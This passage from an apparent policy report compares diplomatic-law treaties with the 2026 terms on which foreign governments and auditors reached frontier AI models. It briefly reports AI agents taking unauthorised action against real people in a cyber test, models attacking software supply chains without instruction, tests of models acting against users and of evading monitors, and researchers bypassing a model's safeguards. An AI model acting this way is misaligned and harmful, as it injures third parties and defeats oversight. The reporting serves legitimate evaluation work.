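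Both explanations come from old opponents of the draft. Denza had chaired the working group that prepared the British case against it, and France had been even more critical. Young's explanation is that most governments hardly cared. Hosts already treated ministers and other very important visitors well. In March 1968 the Foreign Office's security department could not recall a British special mission that had suffered for lack of immunity, even in a communist country.

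Newly independent states supported the treaty for a practical reason. They could not afford embassies everywhere, so they relied on travelling delegations and wanted them treated with the same respect. British officials came to understand this. Yet most of these states did not ratify either. A British diplomat found the foreign ministries of Ivory Coast and Upper Volta tiny and too busy with other things. Wealthier host states probably stayed out because the privileges were so generous, and other states probably did not hurry to join because they had no pressing problem. Governments that want access to AI models may be keener, but many of them will have just as few officials available to work on a treaty.

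### What states use instead

States went on exchanging special missions without the treaty. In September 2015, lawyers for Egypt's ousted governing party asked the London police to arrest Mahmoud Hegazy, the visiting chief of staff of the Egyptian armed forces, over alleged torture. The Foreign Office had accepted the visit as a special mission, and the police made no arrest. The High Court held in 2016 that customary international law protects members of a special mission from arrest and prosecution while the mission lasts, if the receiving state has accepted them as such. The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in 2018, according to *Mahmoud Hegazy*, a case summary by the anti-torture organisation REDRESS.

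The judges took no position on taxes or civil claims. Beyond the core protection, governments mostly set their own terms or agree them visit by visit. Britain asks for at least 15 days' notice, including each visitor's name, title and role, and agrees only to visits on official business. Belgian and German law protect foreign officials who come on an official invitation. Germany told the Council of Europe that any further privileges should depend on each mission's agreed function, which is close to what Britain had wanted in 1968.

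So an unpopular treaty still helped produce a rule that courts apply, though nearly fifty years passed between Bartoš's search and the judgment. The rule is also modest. It stops a government from arresting guests it has accepted, but does not require it to accept them or show them anything.

An evaluator might not even count as such a guest. In an earlier English case, India sought the return of Teja as a fugitive. He carried a Costa Rican document describing its holder as a member of a special mission, but the court rejected his claim to immunity, partly because he had come to conclude a commercial contract and not to deal with the British government. An evaluator who came to test a model at a company's offices would face a similar argument unless the host government had agreed to treat the visit as business between states.

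### The hosts stayed out in 1975

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Representation of States* (1975) covers the delegations that states send to bodies such as the UN, and gives them broadly the same privileges as an embassy. Its preamble presents it as a continuation of the 1961, 1963 and 1969 treaties.

Unlike an embassy, a delegation to an international organisation deals with the organisation, but the host country must still protect the delegates, exempt them from tax and put up with the ones who misbehave. Switzerland does this in Geneva for nearly every state, and few of those states host a comparable organisation where Swiss delegates would need the same treatment. Western governments also tried and failed to give the 1975 treaty on these delegations a *persona non grata* clause like the one in the 1961 Convention. The 1975 treaty instead requires the sending state to recall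 a delegate who gravely and manifestly breaks the host's criminal law, or to waive the delegate's immunity.

None of the countries that host the UN in New York, Geneva and Vienna has joined the 1975 convention. Vanuatu, which has delegates to send but hosts no such headquarters, passed an act to ratify it in 2019 (Republic of Vanuatu, *Vienna Convention on the Representation of States in their Relations*, 2019). One would expect this pattern if hosts bore the burdens and other states gained, although hosting also brings money and prestige, and no host has tried to give it up.

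The hosts also had an alternative, since each negotiates headquarters agreements with the organisations it hosts. In a 1998 case about an envoy to a UN agency in Vienna, Austria's Supreme Court looked first to the headquarters agreement and then to custom, and gave the 1975 convention only limited weight as evidence of custom. States could adopt the convention without the hosts' support, but it does little for a delegate in New York if the United States is not a party. An access treaty would likewise do little unless the states where the developers are based joined it.

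### Couriers, bags and lawsuits

The Commission's 1989 articles would have replaced the different rules on couriers and bags in the earlier conventions with a single set. Governments never called a conference to adopt them, so the United Nations' *Diplomatic and Consular Relations*, a list of legal instruments, includes them only as draft articles. The draft would have barred officials from scanning diplomatic bags electronically, which was hard to accept a few years after someone inside the Libyan mission in London had shot a policewoman dead. Governments that disliked the ban could drop the project and still rely on the 1961 and 1963 rules, which remained in force.

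The 2004 convention concerns state immunity, which limits when one country's courts may hear a claim against another country. According to its preamble, states already generally accepted this immunity as a principle of customary international law. They agreed much less about the exceptions, for example when a government acts as a trader. Britain had passed its State Immunity Act in 1978, and courts elsewhere had worked out rules case by case. A government whose courts already have workable rules gains little by ratifying. In July 2026, WIPO's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* still listed the treaty as not in force. The International Court of Justice has nevertheless treated statements governments made when they adopted the treaty as evidence of customary law.

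### What separates the successes from the rest

The two treaties that nearly every state joined cover people whom every state both sends and receives, and protect them roughly in proportion to their work. The 1975 convention lacked that balance between sending and receiving states, while the special missions convention protected people more than their work warranted. The most useful comparison is between the consular and special missions treaties, because both drew on the 1961 Convention. The drafters reduced the 1961 privileges for consuls but largely kept them for special missions. About 180 states joined the consular treaty, and about 40 joined the special missions convention. The comparison is imperfect, because consuls already had a long record of treaties and practice and special missions did not.

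Settled custom seems to matter less than the 1961 convention's success suggests. States accepted the principle of state immunity long before the 2004 convention on it, yet that convention has fewer parties than the 1969 one on special missions, for which Bartoš found hardly any custom. The 2004 convention has, however, had 35 fewer years to attract parties. A lack of need also doesn't fully explain why some treaties did worse, since custom already protected ambassadors in 1961 and nearly every state still joined that convention.

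The same Commission drafted all six texts, so their results are not independent evidence, and each disappointing result has more than one plausible cause. Timing may also explain part of the gap. The 1961 and 1963 conventions opened for signature while dozens of new states were deciding which treaties to join, and many of those states might have joined whatever the clauses said.

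## On what terms do foreign governments and auditors reach frontier models today?

A foreign government that wants to test an American frontier model before release needs the developer's agreement, and since the summer of 2026 it has also needed the White House not to object. The European Union has a law that entitles it to demand access, but its cybersecurity agency got access to a restricted American model in 2026 only after months of talks.

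Evaluators want access to a model to test it, while cyber defenders such as banks and power companies mostly want to use it. The US government restricted both kinds of access in 2026. In June it used export-control law to cut off every foreign user, which formally included foreign testers. In September it instead asked two companies to make British testers wait.

### Three years of voluntary testing

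In February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing advanced models before their release. No British statute required developers to allow this, and each agreed separately. Most public information about the terms comes from short announcements. In September 2025, AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of safeguards and high-risk capabilities.

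Some of this access has gone well beyond typing questions into a finished product. In November 2025 AISI published tests of whether several of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, would act against their users' intentions. In July 2026 it reported on its attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring systems.

AISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic kept from the general public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version, though no law required it to, and that version completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

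The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and became CAISI under the Trump administration, with a mandate that leans towards national security. By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, exchange research and staff, and share access to models. They published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The April agreement is the closest arrangement in this history to a deal between two governments about access. Even so, the White House tried to keep new models away from AISI in September 2026.

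AISI has also made agreements with counterparts in France, Canada, Australia and Germany, and it belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members compare methods. The network ran a joint exercise in July 2025 on testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and met in Seoul a year later to continue work on best practice. AISI's announcements do not mention that membership gives any right of access to models, and most members could not grant one because the leading developers are American.

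### The US government goes first

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set terms for the US government's own early access to frontier models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

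Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly bars its use as authority for compulsory licensing. The 30-day head start was the result of bargaining. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, so ordinary customers may wait much longer. The order does not mention foreign evaluators. At best, AISI could be one of the "other trusted partners", but it would then get access after the US government, and its place would depend on an American choice. Because the threshold is secret, the British government also could not determine for itself whether a given model was covered. According to RUSI, governments had asked for access before, but not ahead of every other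 organisation and country on criteria that outsiders cannot see.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the arrangement. Ten days into that period, the Commerce Department acted under a different law.

### The June directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. AISI, the US government and several private organisations took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

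On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export either model or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. There was no exception for allies. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

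The letter did not describe the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

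Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and likewise found no risk beyond those other public models already posed (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

The legal basis was thin in places. The Commerce Department relied on two provisions:

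- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets the department require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

The regulation was an odd choice for an order that also applied to Canadians and Britons. A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. It also points to a bill before Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

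Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, that access might amount to handing over the technology because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this argument strained, because existing rules do not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later, before any ruling.

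Imposing them took very little procedure. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau that runs export controls told a congressional committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required.

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported these terms from the letter's text. DW put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

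On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to keep looking for security problems and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often.

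Anthropic also promised that, for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give "designated government partners" expanded early access, lend them technical staff and set aside computing power for their tests. These partners are American. The dispute began when foreigners lost access, but it ended with more access promised to the host state's evaluators and no comparable promise to foreign evaluators.

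On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 government-approved customers. The administration had requested this without issuing a directive. The company called it a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, summed up the objection as "No law. No process. No oversight." For a foreign government, an informal request is probably worse than a directive, because a company can challenge a licence requirement in court, as one of Anthropic's customers did, but there is nothing to challenge when a company has agreed to a request.

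### Who may use the strongest models

Companies that want a model for their own defence have had even less steady access than evaluators. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, in a programme called Project Glasswing (Schneier, 2026, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*). By early June the programme had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

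After the directive, the government restored Mythos 5 on 26 June only to American organisations. Four days later the controls were gone, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over when its other partners, domestic and foreign, could have the model. Ending the legal restriction therefore did not by itself restore the foreign partners' access.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France midway through the eighteen days. Other members had good reason to ask for a more dependable arrangement, and iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported on 18 June that they were working out a scheme for "trusted partners". But according to RUSI, European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, without discussing the directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive, only general remarks on collaboration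 and regulation. There was also news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to grade flaws in AI models, an arrangement between the host state and a developer.

The phrase "trusted partners" may have implied more agreement than there was. In the executive order, it means organisations that a developer and the US government choose together. At the Evian summit, it presumably meant countries, or companies in those countries. The summit produced no terms that a government could cite when requesting access to a model.

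By July the administration seems to have been deciding who could join the companies' programmes. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report of 17 July that, under a government scheme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic needed government approval for its list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI needed it for its list in a similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC cited two unnamed sources, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. But the report fits what both sides had already made public. Lutnick's letter of 26 June included an annex of approved organisations, and OpenAI had said it shared the names of its first customers with the government.

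### The dispute over AISI

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations, before AISI had tested it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation beyond saying at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners.

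For a few weeks, this seemed like it might be one company's decision about one model. The British government quickly pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated the request as covering these models.

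The stated purpose was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet patched them, and a government may want its own networks patched first. But the same argument would apply to British networks, and AISI's tests are one way the British government finds out what it has to prepare for.

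A senior American official also gave Politico a simpler reason, that the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is a little hard to check. AISI had worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June and on GPT-6 Astra in September. Both cases fit the official's account if the US government tested first each time, but Anthropic's June statement lists both governments as testers without giving the order. If so, the policy had delayed AISI's testing but still allowed it before release. AISI lost that pre-release access with Mythos 5.1.

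Another possible explanation is AISI's conduct. Over the summer it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. That might well have made a developer or a government hesitate to send it another powerful model. But neither the company nor the White House gave this as a reason, and AISI announced tighter test security only on 1 October, after the request had become public.

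Reactions split roughly by what people thought AISI had been relying on. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that depended on it for more than another two years "unserious", arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes with early access can look to such a government like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, worried about the loss to safety, since AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI.

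The White House reversed its decision within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that it had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for Britain. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relied on the same Telegraph report, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded to Reuters.

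Neither government appears to have published any terms. The request was first reported withdrawn only seventeen days after it was first reported, and persuasion by one minister, Narayan, seems to have been enough. A government with less influence in Washington could not count on the same result. It made no practical difference to AISI whether the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, as Butcher put it, or only asked, as the September reports had it.

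AISI kept working with models it already had. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without being told to more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the summer's incident. These findings from a foreign evaluator were among the more alarming about either model.

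### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission compel access, at least on paper. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a company that provides a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can require access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these powers from 2 August 2026.

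RUSI rightly contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American executive order. A developer can read the Act and know who may ask for what. But none of the access that made news in 2026 appears to have come through Article 92. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and about three months after the model's launch. It did not get access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers, so it had to negotiate.

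The powers may be less useful than they appear, for at least two reasons. First, RUSI notes that developers are wary of the AI Office because it is a regulator. It may fine a company that shows it a flaw, whereas AISI would give advice. Second, the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and a model that an American developer offers only to American organisations is arguably not on that market. If so, the law would be weakest for unreleased and restricted models, which evaluators most want to see.

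Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies it. The Code calls for them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase, so an evaluator and a developer who disagree about its meaning have to settle the matter themselves.

### Private testers and auditors

Independent organisations also depend on developers' consent, and they have no minister to lobby for them. Several frontier companies have given outside testers access before deployment, which Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, describes as voluntary. Anthropic said in its June statement that "multiple private third-party organizations" had tested Fable 5's safeguards, but did not name them. According to RUSI, some security researchers in the companies' programmes did not know what type of access they had received or how far they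 could probe the model.

Most of this work is evaluation. Audits are harder to find in the public record, which fits Brundage and colleagues' finding that outsiders rarely see the contracts.

The June directive showed that nationality can matter as much as the contract. It covered all foreign persons except permanent residents, whether they were abroad or in the United States. An auditor in London would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and so would a French citizen on a work visa at an American auditing firm. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of listed organisations, which would not have helped an unlisted auditor.

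The directive may also have made developers warier of giving outsiders access. The report behind it came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and an ally. If the government can shut down a product within days of its launch because of a finding by friendly outsiders, a cautious company might admit fewer of them or control more tightly what they may pass on. Anthropic did not react that way in public. It opened a programme through which researchers could submit ways round Fable 5's safeguards, and it began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious such discoveries are. The scale might at least help the next company avoid a dispute over whether a flaw justifies a shutdown.

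### Chinese models

Foreign evaluators have rarely needed Chinese developers' permission to test their models, because several of the leading developers publish their weights. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of these open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Also in July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed a third open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

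AISI's announcements include no agreement with a Chinese developer and no test of a Chinese model before its release. Its evaluators therefore examine these models only after release. They can warn governments about a model's capabilities, but they cannot get a flaw fixed before launch, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. They also learn nothing about models that a Chinese company does not release. If one of these companies stopped publishing its weights, foreign governments would have no established channel for requesting access.

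No government can take a downloaded model away from its users. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push other countries further towards open models, which users can download. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### The terms at the end of 2026

The table does not show what each group can do with a model once it has access, which varies widely even within a row.

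| Who | Basis for access | When | Who can withdraw or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government evaluators, including CAISI | Agreements with developers; voluntary framework under the June executive order | Before release, and for covered models up to 30 days before other partners | The developer, though refusal could be costly |
| AISI | Voluntary arrangements with developers; no statute | Before release since the winter of 2023–24; interrupted in September 2026, reportedly restored in October | The developer; the US government, by licence requirement or mere request |
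| EU AI Office | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | Enforceable from 2 August 2026, for models on the European market | A developer can refuse and risk a fine; the US government could forbid the export |
| ENISA | Negotiation | Mythos 5 from September 2026, about three months after launch | The developer; the US government |
| Private evaluators and auditors | Contracts with developers | Often before release, if the developer chooses | The developer; the US government, for foreign nationals |
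| Foreign companies in programmes such as Glasswing | Company programme, reportedly with US approval of the partner list | Usually after American partners | The developer; the US government |
| Ordinary customers abroad | The developer's terms of service | At general release | The developer; the US government, as in June 2026 |
| Anyone with a copy of published weights | The licence that comes with the weights | After release | In practice nobody, once they have the copy |

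## Is there a common practice of access ready to be written down?

There is no common practice of access to frontier models in the sense that there was one for diplomats. A handful of governments have tested frontier models before release, all since late 2023, and there is no sign that any of them thought international law gave it the right to do so. Evaluators and developers have begun to build a shared vocabulary for this work, which treaty drafters could use, but the people proposing the terms do not yet agree on what each term covers.

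### Practice without a sense of duty

Article 15 of the International Law Commission's statute reserves the word "codification" for fields with "extensive State practice, precedent and doctrine". There is some doctrine, or scholarly writing, on access to AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* mapped categories of risk against a gradient of access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, suggested giving outside researchers, under controlled conditions, the minimum access their work requires. More detailed schemes followed in 2026. But most of this work proposes what access should be, whereas the jurists foreign ministries relied on in 1760 could describe what sovereigns already did.

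Precedent is harder to find. The lawsuit over the June 2026 directive was about an American licence requirement, not a foreign government's right to test, and the US government lifted the controls before any court ruled.

As for state practice, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to November 2023. Three years may be long enough, because custom needs no minimum period. Which states take part matters more. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explain that a rule on diplomatic relations needs very wide practice because all states have such relations, while fewer examples may be enough on other subjects, provided they include the "specially affected" states. A rule on foreign investment, for instance, needs the practice of the countries that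 export capital as well as those that receive it. By the same reasoning, a rule on access to AI models needs the practice of the host states, above all the United States.

The United States also takes a strict view of how custom forms. *International Law Commission Ignores Criticism, Proposes Progressive Rules*, an account of the debate on the 2018 text by the advocacy group C-Fam, quotes an American delegate who insisted on "extensive and virtually uniform practice". American practice on access has been far from uniform. Between June and October 2026 the government reversed its position on foreign users and then, reportedly, on British testers. The International Law Commission would give less weight to the practice of a state whose conduct varies in this way. It cites the Asylum case, in which the International Court of Justice considered whether a state that shelters a fugitive in its embassy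 may decide alone that the offence is political. The Court found "so much uncertainty and contradiction, so much fluctuation and discrepancy" that it could identify no accepted rule.

Even consistent testing would not establish a custom if it were done for convenience or political advantage rather than from a belief that the law requires it. AISI calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Developers have practical reasons to agree, since they get expert testing and good relations with a government. For most of the past three years, the American government simply did not interfere. Inaction can count as state practice, but only if the state holds back because it believes the law requires it to.

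Disputes often reveal such beliefs, because a government that thinks it has a right will usually protest when another government ignores that right. When the White House tried to keep new models from AISI in September 2026, a British minister reportedly responded by lobbying in private. A US official said that the companies were American, which a government would be unlikely to say about something it believed it owed to others.

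The European Union's AI Act does create a legal duty, but compliance with it is not evidence of a customary rule. In the International Law Commission's view, a state does not show that it accepts a customary rule by obeying domestic law because it is domestic law, or by performing a treaty because it is a treaty. If a developer opened its source code to the EU's AI Office, this would show only that the Act works. Ten more countries could pass similar laws without creating a custom, unless they said that they were giving effect to an international obligation.

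Custom can also bind just a few states among themselves. Britain and the United States might develop such a rule if each came to treat access as something it owed the other, but neither seems to do so at present.

A treaty on access would therefore be almost entirely progressive development, but the International Law Commission's work on another project suggests one reason to attempt it anyway. The Commission's *Law of treaties* reports that it first planned a code that merely described the rules on treaties, but decided in 1961 to prepare a convention instead. It thought that a convention would consolidate the law more effectively, and that drafting one would let the many new states take part. There is no law on access to AI models to consolidate, but the argument about participation carries over quite well, since states without a frontier developer have had hardly any say in today's terms.

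### What "access" would have to mean

The drafters of the 1961 Convention did not have to explain what it means to enter an embassy, but what it means to access a model is far from obvious. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a note on a May 2026 meeting, reports that there was still no shared working definition of access.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluator may do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. It calls access to the model "black-box" if the evaluator sees only the outputs, "grey-box" if the evaluator also sees some of the internal workings, and "white-box" if the evaluator sees all of them.

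An evaluator who can only query the released product learns what any customer could get out of it. The product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. The test also comes too late to affect the decision to release. But a developer risks little by allowing this access, because the public already has it. The main dangers are that someone could systematically collect answers and train a copy on them, or that a newly discovered way around the safeguards could leak.

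Before release, a developer can also provide a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. This shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. The evaluator can compare results with and without the filters to estimate how much protection they give. But nobody can try every possible question, and testing by questions alone has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. A malicious evaluator could also use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

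Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw record can reveal that a model declined a task it was able to do, or that it was reasoning towards something harmful. The record's value depends on whether it reflects how the model reached the answer, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers at higher levels of disclosure explain what they do to keep it faithful. A leaked record could help someone copy the model or get round its safeguards.

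Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. The result needs some interpretation, because the extra training may also have taught the model something new. The evaluator also ends up with a set of training examples that make the model more dangerous and would be useful to an attacker.

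With deeper access, evaluators can see log-probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or word fragment. These let an evaluator estimate the model's abilities from fewer attempts. However, researchers have also used them to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture.

Activations are the numbers that pass through a model's layers as it works. An evaluator can search them for patterns associated with behaviour such as lying or deliberate underperformance, which might catch behaviour that never shows in the model's answers. The evidence comes mainly from models with published weights, because by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Developers worry that someone who sees enough of the activations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

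An evaluator with a copy of the weights could do all of this without asking again, but anyone who stole that copy would have the whole model. The weights alone also do not show how the company has set up the product, which tools the model can use or which filters surround it. Evaluators rarely need a copy, because a suitable interface lets them examine and alter the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A treaty would therefore do better to define access by what evaluators may do than by what the developer gives them.

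Some questions are about the company, and evaluators cannot answer them with access to the model alone. Training data can suggest which dangerous subjects the model was trained on, and internal test reports can show whether the developer published only its best results. Staff can explain how the company decided to release the model. None of this proves that the documents are complete. Leaks of this material could also be serious, since details of the training data are close to a recipe for a rival model, and test transcripts may contain information about pathogens. A developer can limit the exposure by answering a narrow question. OpenAI, for instance, confirmed to the independent evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

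The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. With log-probabilities, for example, an evaluator needs fewer attempts and therefore less time. But Charnock and colleagues stress that the kinds are not interchangeable, since an evaluator with a complete description of the training data could still miss a backdoor. If a treaty required "access" without specifying the kind or duration, a developer could comply by providing documents when the evaluator needed the model, or a week when the work took a month.

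### Three ways to grade it

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. The lowest level offers black-box access, the middle grey-box and the highest white-box, with more information at each step. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, and the middle level for large jumps in ability. They think developers could already provide the middle level safely.

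Brundage and colleagues start from the other end and ask how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. They describe four AI Assurance Levels:

- At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely takes the company's word for the rest. This costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000.
- At level 2, the work takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They can catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but could miss a secret training run.
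- At level 3, auditors stay for years, with white-box access and authority to look into anything. They should catch most concealment.
- At level 4, several independent teams watch continuously, inspect buildings without warning and verify the hardware itself, on the assumption that the company may be trying to deceive them.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately, expected level 2 by the middle of the year, and put level 4 at late 2027 at the earliest. They call level 4 "treaty-grade" because they have arms control in mind, such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. Level 4 is for a government that needs to be sure a rival isn't secretly training another model. An access convention could start at a lower level, since a government that wants to know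 whether a new model can break into its networks can learn a lot at level 1 or 2.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, examines the risks to the developer. It includes a matrix of access types and security risks, such as theft of the model, with most combinations rated low, medium or high. Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access in the matrix, rated high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use and access that continues after it should have ended. Reading the internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure.

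However, deeper access is not always riskier. Plain queries and test results are the least risky types overall, but plain queries rate high for bypassing safeguards and test results rate high for accidental exposure. Stolen passwords and unclosed accounts are a problem at every level. A treaty that required strict security only for white-box access would miss some fairly ordinary ways of losing secrets.

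All three papers treat deeper access as more informative and riskier, and all three recommend secure environments in which evaluators can work without taking sensitive material away. They agree less about which access level particular items belong to. Hurel and colleagues borrow the level names from Charnock and colleagues, but put the raw reasoning record and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, one level higher.

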